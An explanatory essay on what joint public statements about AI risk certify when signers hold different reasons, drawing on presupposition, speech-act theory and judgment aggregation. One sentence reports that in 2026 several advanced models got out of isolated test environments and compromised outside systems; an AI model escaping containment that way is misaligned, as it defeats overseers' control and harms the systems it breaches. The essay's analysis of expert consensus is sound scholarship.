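# What joint expert statements on AI risk certify when signers disagree about the reasons

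## What joint statements on AI catastrophe are and what they could certify

A joint statement on AI risk is a public text that many people sign as individuals. It is usually short, ranging from a single sentence to an open letter of several paragraphs. Since March 2023, AI researchers, company executives and public figures have signed a series of these statements, saying that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or that governments and companies should slow it down or restrict it.

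Journalists and officials tend to learn of these statements from headlines that give the number of experts who signed. The signers do agree on something, since they all signed the same words. But they often have different reasons for signing, and some of those reasons conflict, so it takes some work to say what the agreement covers.

### The main statements

These are the five main statements up to the summer of 2026:

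- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute is a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Professors, chief executives and members of the public signed. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, gave the early count; the total later passed 30,000.
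- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that puts extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center is a non-profit in San Francisco. Its signers include AI professors, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and scholars from other fields. The center lists several hundred names and gives no total.
- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence, a call to prohibit AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Nobel laureates, a retired admiral, evangelical leaders and actors among the signers. There were more than 700 at launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants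 urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015.
- March 2026: *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) consists of 33 principles, on matters from off-switches to child protection. The Future of Life Institute hosts it among its open letters. More than 200 organisations endorse it, including trade unions, religious groups and parents' groups, along with individuals as far apart as the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.
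- July 2026: in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the companies that build the most capable AI ask the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) records the number at launch on 28 July. It stood at 1,171 a day later and passed 1,300 in August. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, backed the effort, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

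In September 2026, over 100 AI experts asked for independent oversight of the leading companies, as Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*. In October, a larger group of scientists called for an international body to set and enforce safety standards. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) gives a rough count of them, and EFE's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* gives 420, from more than thirty countries. The scientists wrote after several advanced models had got out of isolated test environments and compromised outside systems.

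The newest is *The MisAnthropic Statement* of 18 November, which the Center for AI Safety led and released the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Its signers declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signers within a week. They hold very different views about AI risk. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Another signer is Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, whom Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, links to "e/acc", a movement that wants AI to advance faster.

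The signature counts do not all measure the same thing. The Statement on Superintelligence went from about 700 names to 134,015 because the organisers opened it to everyone. The Future of Life Institute checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names. These checks help establish that signers are real people, but they don't test knowledge of AI. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety confirmed its signers by email or personal contact. It sorts them roughly into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". A director of marketing science at Meta appears among the AI scientists, while Martin Hellman, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, appears among the other figures. *Pacing the Frontier* has the strictest entry rule of the five because every signer works at a frontier company, but this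 also gives many of them a financial interest in what governments do next.

A joint statement also differs from a jointly written paper, where the co-writers endorse the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026) reports one such paper, published in September 2026 by Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, which argued that automated AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in AI progress. People who sign a statement usually have no part in writing it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the pause letter with advice from Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and the other signers first heard of it when the institute asked them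 to sign it as it stood.

Some organisers let signers add a note. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the Pro-Human declaration but noted that some of its provisions on liability and competition would need more work. *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,171 signers and carries 76 personal comments, so readers can see the thinking of at most about one signer in fifteen.

### Premises, conclusions and routes to catastrophe

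Suppose three researchers sign a one-line statement that governments should have the means to slow AI down. The first expects AI systems to escape human control. The second thinks engineers will keep AI obedient, but worries that terrorists will order it to design a weapon. The third worries that a government will use AI to make itself impossible to remove. Each thinks the other two dangers are unlikely.

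The conclusion is the claim or request that the signers endorse, in this case that governments should have the means to slow AI down. A premise is a claim that someone offers, or privately holds, as a reason for the conclusion. In the example, each researcher's main premise concerns a different route to catastrophe, meaning a way AI could cause disaster: loss of control for the first researcher, deliberate misuse for her colleague, and concentration of power for the last. Premises can also be about other things. For example, all three researchers might accept that no company will slow down unless its rivals do, which is a premise for wanting governments involved.

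A statement certifies a claim if it gives good evidence that the signers, taken together, accept that claim. Whether the claim is true is a separate question. The three signatures certify the conclusion, which all three researchers accept, but not any of the routes to it, since each route has one supporter and two doubters. Someone who saw only the text and the names couldn't tell that the researchers disagree about the routes, because the statement would look the same if all three feared only loss of control.

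Signers of real statements also differ in their reasons, though the reasons are seldom so neatly opposed. In the comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Dawn Song of Meta begins with AI agents that find and exploit flaws in software. When the extinction statement came out, The Decoder quoted Charlotte Siegmann, who co-founded a think tank on AI risk, as saying that there were many reasons for concern, including abuse, competition, carelessness and the unsolved problem of controlling AI systems. A signer could accept any one of these reasons and reject the others.

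### Belief, truth and action

A person may cite a joint statement to support any of three claims: that the signers believe something, that what they believe is true, or that somebody should act on it. People easily mistake one claim for another. Each can hold without the others, and the record of joint statements includes examples of this for all three.

A signature is imperfect evidence of what the signer believes. The pause letter leaked onto social media before its planned release, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. That problem was temporary, because the Future of Life Institute tightened its process afterwards. A more lasting problem is that people can sign a text without believing all of it. The institute wrote that its signers did not all agree with the letter "a hundred percent", and that this was fine. It said the same to anyone who thought that artificial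 general intelligence (AI that matches the best humans at almost any task) was hype, since they might still worry about criminals misusing existing systems. A signature on the pause letter was therefore decent evidence that the signer wanted a pause, but weaker evidence that they expected machines to rival people soon, even though the letter discusses that prospect at some length.

The institute acknowledged in the same document that a widely shared belief may be false. It explained that it worked on the assumption that such AI was possible and would come sooner than many had expected, then added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." If they had been wrong, people who shared the assumption would have signed just as sincerely, and the list would have been just as long. Shared belief among experts can still be evidence of truth, but how strong that evidence is depends on how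 the experts came to hold the belief, which a list of names doesn't show.

A person can accept that AI is dangerous and still reject a proposed remedy. The Next Web collected objections of this kind to *Pacing the Frontier*. The economist Christian Catalini questioned whether the plan would work, asking why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, raised the question of who should move first, saying of the company heads who had signed that "they could just stop". Both objections are compatible with believing that AI development might outrun human control. The signers of the extinction statement committed themselves to a priority but not to any measure, so a supporter of a moratorium and a supporter of more research funding could both sign it.

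News reports often attribute positions to signers that their joint statement doesn't take. For example, ABC11 ran a CNN story titled *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* asks for tools that would make a slowdown possible later, and The Next Web noted that the signers did not ask anyone to slow down now. Some of them do want that, including Gao, who wrote in his comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". The headline fits Gao's view but goes beyond what the other thousand or so signers agreed to.

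### Common knowledge as an aim

Joint statements have obvious defects as opinion polls, but their organisers have mostly described a different purpose. The Center for AI Safety wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that its statement was meant to "open up discussion" and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. The organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence gave the same aim. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

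In philosophy and game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. These further levels of knowledge affect what people do. Suppose nine of the ten researchers in a laboratory privately worry about extinction. Each of the nine suspects that the others would think the worry foolish, so each keeps quiet and takes the silence of the other eight as confirmation. An anonymous survey would help a little by showing its readers how many people were worried, but they still wouldn't know which colleagues were worried or whether those colleagues had read the survey too. A public list of the nine names would remove both doubts, and any of the nine could then raise the subject with the others.

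The same mechanism matters more between competitors. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute said in 2023 that it believed the labs themselves would like a pause but felt they had to keep up. A company head might be willing to slow down only if her rivals did too. Learning that they are privately worried doesn't help her if they don't know that she is worried as well. Chief scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta appear on one public list, which partly solves this problem.

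A statement can fully achieve this aim even if its signers dispute every premise. If one chief scientist fears loss of control and another fears misuse, each still learns that the other would support tools for pacing development, and each knows that the other has learned it. This is probably the best defence of short texts that leave the reasons out, since each added reason would put off some signers.

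A public list of signers also makes absences common knowledge. The center's press release pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, was missing, although Hinton and Bengio, with whom he shared the 2018 Turing Award, headed the list. Readers learned that the three disagreed about the statement but had to look elsewhere for the reasons.

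Common knowledge that people are worried is not a commitment to act either. Over 30,000 people signed the pause letter, but Silicon Valley did not heed it, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted two years later. The letter made it widely known that many people wanted a pause, but a lab deciding whether to stop needed to know that its competitors would stop too, and professors' signatures could not show that. Disagreements about the reasons may also return once there is a concrete decision to make. Two chief scientists can agree for different reasons to create a way to pause AI development, but the one who fears loss of control will want to use it when AI starts to automate research, while the one who fears misuse may see no reason to use it until a dangerous model is about to be released to the public.

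## Working out what a signature commits its signer to

Two people can sign the same statement, fall out later over what to do, and both be faithful to what they signed. To check, a reader has to go back to the wording, because it is the only thing that every signer saw and accepted. For most statements this takes a few minutes and has four steps:

1. Mark the request or claim. This is the conclusion, and it usually sits near a phrase such as "should", "we call for" or "we request".
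2. Mark the reasons that appear in the text, and keep their hedges. If the text has "could", then "could" is what people signed.
3. Mark what the text presupposes, meaning what it takes for granted without stating it.
4. List what the text leaves open, such as how likely the danger is, when it might come, by which route, and who should do what about it.

Presuppositions are the easiest of these to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) explains them with the sentence "It's the knave that stole the tarts." This entails that the knave did something illegal, meaning that he must have done so if the sentence is true. It also presupposes that there is a knave. The negation, "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts," no longer implies that he broke the law, but it still presupposes that he exists. Anyone who sincerely utters the original sentence should accept both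 claims, so a reader can hold a signer to what a statement presupposes as well as what it entails.

Under the entailment test, a sincere signature commits its signer to what the text entails, including its presuppositions, but not to any of the separate grounds that would each be enough to support it. A reader therefore can't infer a signer's reason from the conclusion.

Suppose 20% of researchers fear loss of control, another 20% fear misuse, another 20% fear concentration of power, and the remaining 40% see no serious danger. Everyone with one of these fears signs a statement that AI is dangerous, and nobody else does. Before we know whether a particular researcher signed, there is a 60% chance that she thinks AI is dangerous and a 20% chance that she fears loss of control. Once we learn that she signed, those chances rise to 100% and 33%, so we know that she thinks AI is dangerous, but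 loss of control is still probably not her reason.

A looser test, which counted support for a conclusion as support for anything that implies it, would also lead to absurd results. "AI is dangerous and the moon is hollow" implies that AI is dangerous. A signature under "AI is dangerous" would then support the longer claim, and therefore the claim that the moon is hollow.

### The extinction statement

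The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement claims that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The remaining words place this priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement gives no reasons.

The statement does presuppose that the risk exists, because "the risk of extinction from AI" is a definite description, and such phrases normally presuppose that the thing they describe exists. The negation test confirms this, since someone who said that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should *not* be a global priority would still be granting that there is such a risk. A signer is therefore committed to the claim that AI poses some risk of extinction, large enough to deserve priority. That might mean one chance in three or one in a thousand, since a small chance of losing everyone could be enough.

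The sentence leaves open the probability, the date, the route and the remedy. "Alongside" groups AI with nuclear war without ranking them as equals. The Center for AI Safety went further in its press release, where the headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War" and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for "the same level of effort". Bova reported in Entrepreneur that Hendrycks had also listed "numerous pathways" in an email, including bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics and misinformation on a global scale. These are the organiser's views, and the signers did not endorse them by signing the statement.

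Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on computer security, signed the statement and was surprised by the press coverage. On 1 June 2023, two days after its release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He thought AI posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had taken the statement to mean that. When he agreed to sign, he thought the three risks belonged in the same category and that the world could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have focused on the word "extinction" rather than the comparison, and ended by saying that he should learn not to sign group statements.

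Schneier agreed with the statement's ranking of the risk but rejected its presupposition that AI poses a risk of extinction. One of the headlines that surprised him was *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), in the New York Times. The headline was a fair reading of the sentence, but it presented the presupposition, which Schneier had paid little attention to, as the signers' main message.

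The entailment test applies to sincere signatures, and Schneier was sincere, so the test needs a further condition that the signer noticed what the text entails. He reads closely for a living, yet he missed it in a text of 22 words. But he is one of several hundred signers, and the phrase he missed is in the first half of the sentence, so it would be surprising if most of the others had missed it too. Nobody knows how many did, because a misreading goes unrecorded unless the signer writes about it. The statement is still good evidence that its signers, taken together, believed in some risk of extinction, though it is weaker evidence of what any one of them believed.

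On the day of the release, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher and two computer scientists, raised a different objection in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and asked whether the signers really thought that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, the critics argued, the industry leaders who signed should shut down their data centres at once, and the researchers should stop trying to make existing systems safe and call for their elimination. Since the signers were doing neither, the critics inferred that the signers probably believed that "runaway AI is a way off yet" and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. In that case, the critics concluded, more immediate harms should come first, such as inequality and the use of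 AI by power-hungry governments, and people should talk less about what to worry about and more about what to do.

The critics were guessing at the signers' beliefs, without a survey to support them. Executives' behaviour is also weak evidence of their beliefs, because they may keep building something they fear if they expect their rivals to build it anyway. But the guess was reasonable, and at least one signer, Schneier, quoted the passage and agreed with it.

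Even if the critics were right about most of the signers, those signers would not have signed anything they believed was false, because the statement gives no date. The objection works only if "priority" implies that the danger is close, and people often give priority to dangers with no known date, such as the next pandemic. Hendrycks made this comparison in the press release, noting that pandemics had not been on the public's radar before COVID-19 and that it was "not too early" to prepare for AI. The critics' argument is much stronger against readers who took the statement as a sign that experts thought extinction was near.

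The critics also found the phrase "from AI" ambiguous, but thought it implied an autonomous rogue agent, and they objected that people misusing AI were the more likely danger. Hendrycks's list of pathways includes people using AI to make bioweapons. So on the day the statement was released, Hendrycks and the critics read this key phrase differently, and a signer could have accepted either reading.

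### *Pacing the Frontier* and its hedges

Three years later, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did endorse some reasons. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government for work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its two-paragraph preamble says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but there is "a real risk" that capabilities outrun human understanding and control. It adds that society "may need the option to buy time", that competition discourages anyone from slowing down alone, and that the tools for a joint slowdown don't yet exist.

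Most of these are hedged, and the hedges affect what a signer is committed to. The sentence about the companies has two hedges, "believe" and "could", and both block entailments. Neither "the king believes that the knave stole the tarts" nor "maybe the knave stole the tarts" entails that the knave did anything illegal. So a researcher who thinks her bosses are deluding themselves about automation could sign the sentence in good conscience.

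The preamble also contains assumptions. Nate Soares objected to the words "To realize AI's potential" in a clause-by-clause reading that appears in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Soares called the words a framing device that "bakes in the assumption" that AI is a grand good thing in need of a little extra care, when AI could also wipe everyone out. Mowshowitz found the objection too harsh but would have preferred "potential upside".

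The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, published the most detailed assessment of the letter. Its report breaks the letter down into three claims and evaluates each one. The restatements are all stronger or more definite than the text:

| Claim as restated by the Institute for Progress | Wording in *Pacing the Frontier* | What a signer is committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies are close to fully automating AI research and development | The companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" | The companies hold this belief |
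| Automating AI research would pose serious risks | There is "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond understanding or control | Such an acceleration is a real possibility |
| Building the option to "pace" is a good way to address those risks | Society "may need the option to buy time", and the tools are missing | The government should support work on the tools |

The largest gap is in the top row, where "believe they could be close" has become "are close" and "fully" is new. The institute defines full automation as AI systems running the entire research process, but the letter's "automating AI research" could mean much less.

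The institute was also inconsistent about how the claims relate to the letter. According to the report's summary, the letter entails them, but according to the introduction, they "motivated" it. In a shorter version for the blog Noahpinion, Fist and Khan described the letter as "implicitly arguing" them. Only entailment would commit every signer to the claims, because a motive might belong to the organisers alone and an implicit argument is one that a reader has supplied. The letter does not entail the claim that companies are close to full automation, so that claim is at most a motive.

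The Institute for Progress focused mainly on whether the claims are true. It found that the claim about automation is uncertain but has empirical support. The length of the software tasks that AI can handle has been doubling about every seven months, and in a simple forecast, the research organisation METR projects that AI will do over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. But independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in overall capabilities as of August 2026. The claims about serious risks and about pacing as a remedy were harder to measure and depended more on qualitative arguments, but the institute couldn't rule them out and thought some preparation was warranted.

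These verdicts don't fully apply to the letter. If new evidence showed that full automation was twenty years away, the institute's version of the claim would be false, but the sentence people signed could still be true because the companies might have believed otherwise.

One of the institute's two complaints about the text was that it lacks "specific justification" for any of the three claims, and that a proper evaluation would need "more than just open letters and private studies from AI companies". This is correct, and it matters to anyone who wants to cite the letter as evidence that automation is near. Zvi replied to a similar criticism that putting such evidence in the letter would have been a serious mistake. His reply defends the letter as a way of gathering support, but it doesn't answer the complaint.

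The institute's own writings support the other complaint, that "pacing" is vague. A footnote to the report uses "pace" to mean limiting the speed of automated AI research. Fist and Khan use it to mean slowing progress *toward* full automation. A government could do either without the other. The policy that the institute finally proposes differs from both. It would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and encourage any company that crosses one to move staff and computing power to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Under that policy, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

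Signers differ over this as much as their readers do. Zvi collected comments from several, including three who can sincerely ask for the same tools despite their different views on slowing down. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". His colleague Dean Ball did not know "whether or when" slowing down would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. Another OpenAI signer, who posts as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight against a permanent pause.

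### Long texts and short ones

Soares complained that readers would take the letter's phrase "address emerging risks" to mean AI models that break out of test environments today, while signers could privately mean machines that replace humanity. Zvi agreed that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", but approved of it. He placed the letter on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that nobody could have made it more explicit without losing signers. Soares wanted it to mention an option to "stop" before automated research accelerates out of control. Zvi preferred that version too, but thought that the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. Fortune (2026) also found the letter "notably careful and slightly vague", and suggested that its drafters may have had the political climate in mind, since the Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models.

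Hendrycks had faced the same choice in 2023. He told the New York Times that he hadn't wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because it would dilute the message. According to Roose, he kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. He told Fortune that with a longer text, "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

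Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is a good example of how brevity can attract signers. He had criticised the pause letter for missing "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and then signed a one-sentence statement that neither called for a pause nor included technical detail. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail was a large part of the attraction for company leaders, since the statement made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. If so, some people sign a short text because it requires nothing of them.

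A longer text states more premises, but its signers don't necessarily accept more of them. Suppose 1,000 people would sign a request on its own. The organisers then add five premises, each of which 80% of these people accept, independently of the others. If people sign only when they agree with every line, about 330 will sign, and each of them will accept the whole text. If they sign when they accept at least three of the five premises, about 940 will sign, but only about 35% of those signers will accept all five. Signing under this looser standard also provides almost no new evidence that someone accepts a particular premise, because 83% of signers accept it, compared with 80% of the original 1,000. Real people who accept one premise will tend to accept the others, which reduces both effects, but adding premises still either lowers the number of signatures or makes each one weaker evidence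 of what its signer accepts.

The pause letter was closer to the relaxed case, because its organisers were content for people to sign without agreeing to all of it. Its extra length also doesn't always add premises, since some of its best-known lines are questions, such as whether we should "automate away all the jobs" or "risk loss of control of our civilisation". A professor of AI complained in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* that none of these scenarios outlined a specific pathway to extinction, which left readers with "a generic sense of alarm". A signer who would answer "no" to all of the questions hasn't said that any of the dangers they raise is likely.

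A reader who wants to know whether experts accept a particular premise is better served by a short text that states it. The extinction statement works well for this, but only for the premise that the risk exists. *Pacing the Frontier* covers more premises, but with hedges.

### Asserting, endorsing and requesting

The entailment test treats a signature as an expression of belief, but people also do other things when they sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* distinguishes the acts people perform with words partly by the state of mind each expresses. An assertion expresses a belief and a request expresses a desire, and each is sincere only if the speaker has that belief or desire.

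Assertions and requests also relate to the world in opposite ways. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the cart, the list is wrong, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the cart. Assertions are like the detective's list, and requests are like the shopper's. A government can refuse the request in *Pacing the Frontier*, but no finding about AI could make it false. The preamble is a set of assertions, and evidence could show that some of them are wrong.

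If signing a statement means asserting it, every signer vouches for every sentence and is answerable for any false premise. If it means making a request, a signature shows only what the signer wants to happen, and the preamble is there to persuade the government. *Pacing the Frontier* explicitly makes a request, in a sentence beginning "We request", and anyone who signs it makes that request. But the organisers present the whole text as the employees' statement, so it would be odd for a signer to disown the preamble altogether. A signature is most sensibly read as firm support for the request and weaker support for the premises, especially where a signer could think a premise slightly wrong and still want the requested tools.

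Endorsing is looser than either, since a person can endorse a document as a whole, as one endorses a candidate, while disliking parts of it. Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, used the word in a 2019 argument against petitions, which is quoted at length in *Should Philosophers Sign Petitions or Open Letters?* (2019), a post on the law professors' blog The Faculty Lounge. A petition is distinctive, she wrote, because after arguing for a position "it lists the names of people who endorse the position", and so tries to persuade by their number and respectability. Callard thought philosophers should refuse to persuade people this way. The post replied that a consensus of people with real expertise helps others make decisions, and gave climate scientists as the example. Its author signs letters only on subjects within his own academic fields.

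Callard added that if you strip the signatures off a petition, you will find an argument. That is true of the pause letter and partly true of *Pacing the Frontier*. The extinction statement contains no argument, so nearly all of its power to persuade comes from who signed it, which makes it more important to know what they meant. In a 2025 newsletter, the Center for AI Safety described its statement as an attempt to establish a consensus about risks, in contrast to the pause letter's call for a specific policy. On that account, the signers were asserting something. Schneier, who wanted the world to put as much effort into AI risk as into pandemics, had signed it more as a request. His signature was sincere and accurate as a request but a mistake as an assertion.

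People can also take back what they have asserted or endorsed, and a list of names is a poor record of that. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, signed the extinction statement as head of the start-up Inflection AI. Less than four months later, he called AI's existential threat a "completely bonkers distraction" and said there were "like 101 more practical issues" to discuss (Confino, 2023). Unlike Schneier, who had kept the priority but dropped the claim about extinction, Suleyman objected to the priority. Perhaps he had changed his mind, or had never read "global priority" as strongly as others did. The Center for AI Safety still lists him among the signers, under the job he held in May 2023.

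## Telling a vote on reasons from a vote on the conclusion

A list of signers shows who accepted a conclusion, but readers usually want to know the group's reasons as well. Asking every signer about each possible reason and counting the answers may not settle this, because the counts can contradict one another even when every signer is consistent. Legal scholars noticed this problem in how courts vote, and it led to judgment aggregation, the theory of combining many people's yes-or-no judgments on connected claims into one consistent set.

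### Three judges and a contract

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and not otherwise. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take this example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, and give the judges these views:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
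|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly to the facts as that judge sees them. But the majority results in the bottom row are inconsistent with the law, because most judges find a valid contract and most find a breach, yet most also find the defendant not liable.

This happens because the two majorities are made up of different judges. Judges A and C found a contract, and Judges B and C found a breach. Only Judge C found both, so only Judge C has grounds to hold the defendant liable. The verdict therefore depends on what the judges vote on. The defendant goes free if they vote on liability directly, but he has to pay if they vote on the contract and the breach separately and then apply the law to the results.

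Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and the more general name is the discursive dilemma. Majority votes on the premises contradict the majority vote on the conclusion, even though each voter is consistent. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, explains that this can happen whenever a group, not only a court, votes on three or more claims that can't all be true together but could be if any one of them were dropped. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "he is not liable" are claims of this kind. The dilemma can't arise when a group votes on a single claim or on several unconnected ones.

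A panel of AI experts could easily run into the same trouble. Suppose three advisers agree that the government should build tools for slowing AI down if and only if companies are close to automating AI research and automation would be dangerous. The first adviser thinks automation is close but safe. The second thinks it is dangerous but decades away. The third thinks it is both close and dangerous. If the panel writes its report by taking a majority vote on each claim, it will tell the government that automation is close and dangerous, but that the government should not build the tools.

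A group can even reject a conclusion unanimously when a majority accepts each premise for it. List and Pettit describe three employees who vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree, by two votes to one each time, that the danger is serious, that the guard would work, and that they could bear the loss of pay. But each employee rejects a different premise, so all three vote against the guard.

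### The List and Pettit theorem

Majority voting is only one way of counting, and a group in this position might hope to find a better one. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The procedure works whatever the members think, as long as each member has a view on every claim, doesn't contradict herself, and accepts whatever follows from her other judgments.
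- **Anonymity.** Every member counts equally, so if two members swapped ballots, the result would be the same.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a claim depends only on the votes on that claim, and the group uses the same rule for every claim.
- **Collective rationality.** The group's own judgments are as orderly as its members'. They are complete (for every claim, the group accepts either the claim or its negation), they are consistent, and they include whatever follows from them.

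The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent claims and also judge whether both are true. In the contract case, the independent claims are that there was a contract and that there was a breach, and the defendant is liable exactly when both are true.

The table of judges contains most of the proof. Two judges accept "there was a contract", two accept "there was a breach", and two accept "he is not liable". Anonymity makes it irrelevant which two judges accept a claim, so systematicity requires claims with equally many votes to get the same result. The court must therefore accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that he is liable, since it has not accepted that he isn't. But liability implies that there was a contract, which the court has not accepted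 either.

The same argument works for any larger court with an odd number of judges, because we can add judges in pairs. In each pair, one judge accepts the contract, the breach and liability, and the other rejects them all, so the three claims in the proof still get equal numbers of votes. The proof is simpler with an even number of judges, because half can find the defendant liable and half not liable. The court must then accept both verdicts or neither.

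The proof never assumes that the majority wins, so raising the bar to two thirds or to unanimity doesn't help. Under a unanimity rule, the court in the table would accept none of the claims and would fail to be complete. A group can escape only by giving up one of the conditions, and List and Pettit describe four workable ways to do it:

| What the group does | Condition it gives up | What this costs |
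|---|---|---|
| Relies on its members' views lining up | Universal domain | The procedure can fail if their views don't line up |
| Lets one member decide | Anonymity | The other members' judgments don't count |
| Votes on the premises and derives the rest | Systematicity | The group may overrule a majority on the conclusion |
| Accepts only what all its members accept | Completeness | The group may leave many claims undecided |

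List and Pettit also consider groups that put up with contradictions or ignore what follows from their judgments, but a group could hardly act on the results.

Members' views line up if the members could stand in a single row so that, for every claim, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then in the majority on every claim. The majority's judgments are therefore the same as hers, and they are consistent if hers are. AI researchers might line up if they differed only in how worried they were, but they often won't if they disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, since the person who worries most about misuse may worry least about loss of control.

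A group that doesn't want to require unanimity can sometimes require a large majority instead. In the contract case, if each judge is consistent, any threshold above two thirds prevents the court from accepting a contract, a breach and no liability. Each of those three majorities would leave out fewer than a third of the judges, so at least one judge would have to belong to all three and contradict himself or herself. But the court may still fail to draw obvious conclusions. On a court of nine that requires seven votes, seven judges could find a contract and seven could find a breach while only five found both. The court would then accept both premises and have no view on liability.

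Later theorems showed that weakening the conditions helps little. As List recounts, Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showed in 2006 that if a group drops anonymity and keeps everything else, only dictatorships are left. Systematicity combines independence, which makes the result on each claim depend only on the votes on that claim, with neutrality, which requires the same rule for every claim. For many sets of claims, dropping neutrality leaves only dictatorships and procedures that give the same answer whatever the members think. In 2008, Philippe Mongin weakened independence by requiring it only for the simplest claims, while also requiring the group to accept anything its members unanimously accept. For certain sets of claims, he still found only dictatorships.

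The results about completeness are the most relevant to joint statements. If a group may leave claims undecided but must still accept whatever follows from its judgments, the other conditions generally lead to an oligarchy, in which the group accepts exactly what a fixed set of members all accept. If all members must count equally, that set includes everyone, so the group accepts only what is unanimous.

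### Two procedures and what each delivers

List thinks that the most promising escape is to give up independence, and the simplest way to do so is a premise-based procedure:

1. The group agrees on a list of premises, none of which settles another, and on how the conclusion depends on them.
2. Every member votes yes or no on each premise.
3. The group accepts the premises that win a majority and rejects the others.
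4. The group works out the conclusion from those results, without voting on it.

In a conclusion-based procedure, the reasoning happens in private:

1. The group agrees on the conclusion it has to decide.
2. Every member works out an answer from whatever premises that member accepts.
3. Every member votes yes or no on the conclusion.
4. The majority's answer stands, and the group takes no position on the premises.

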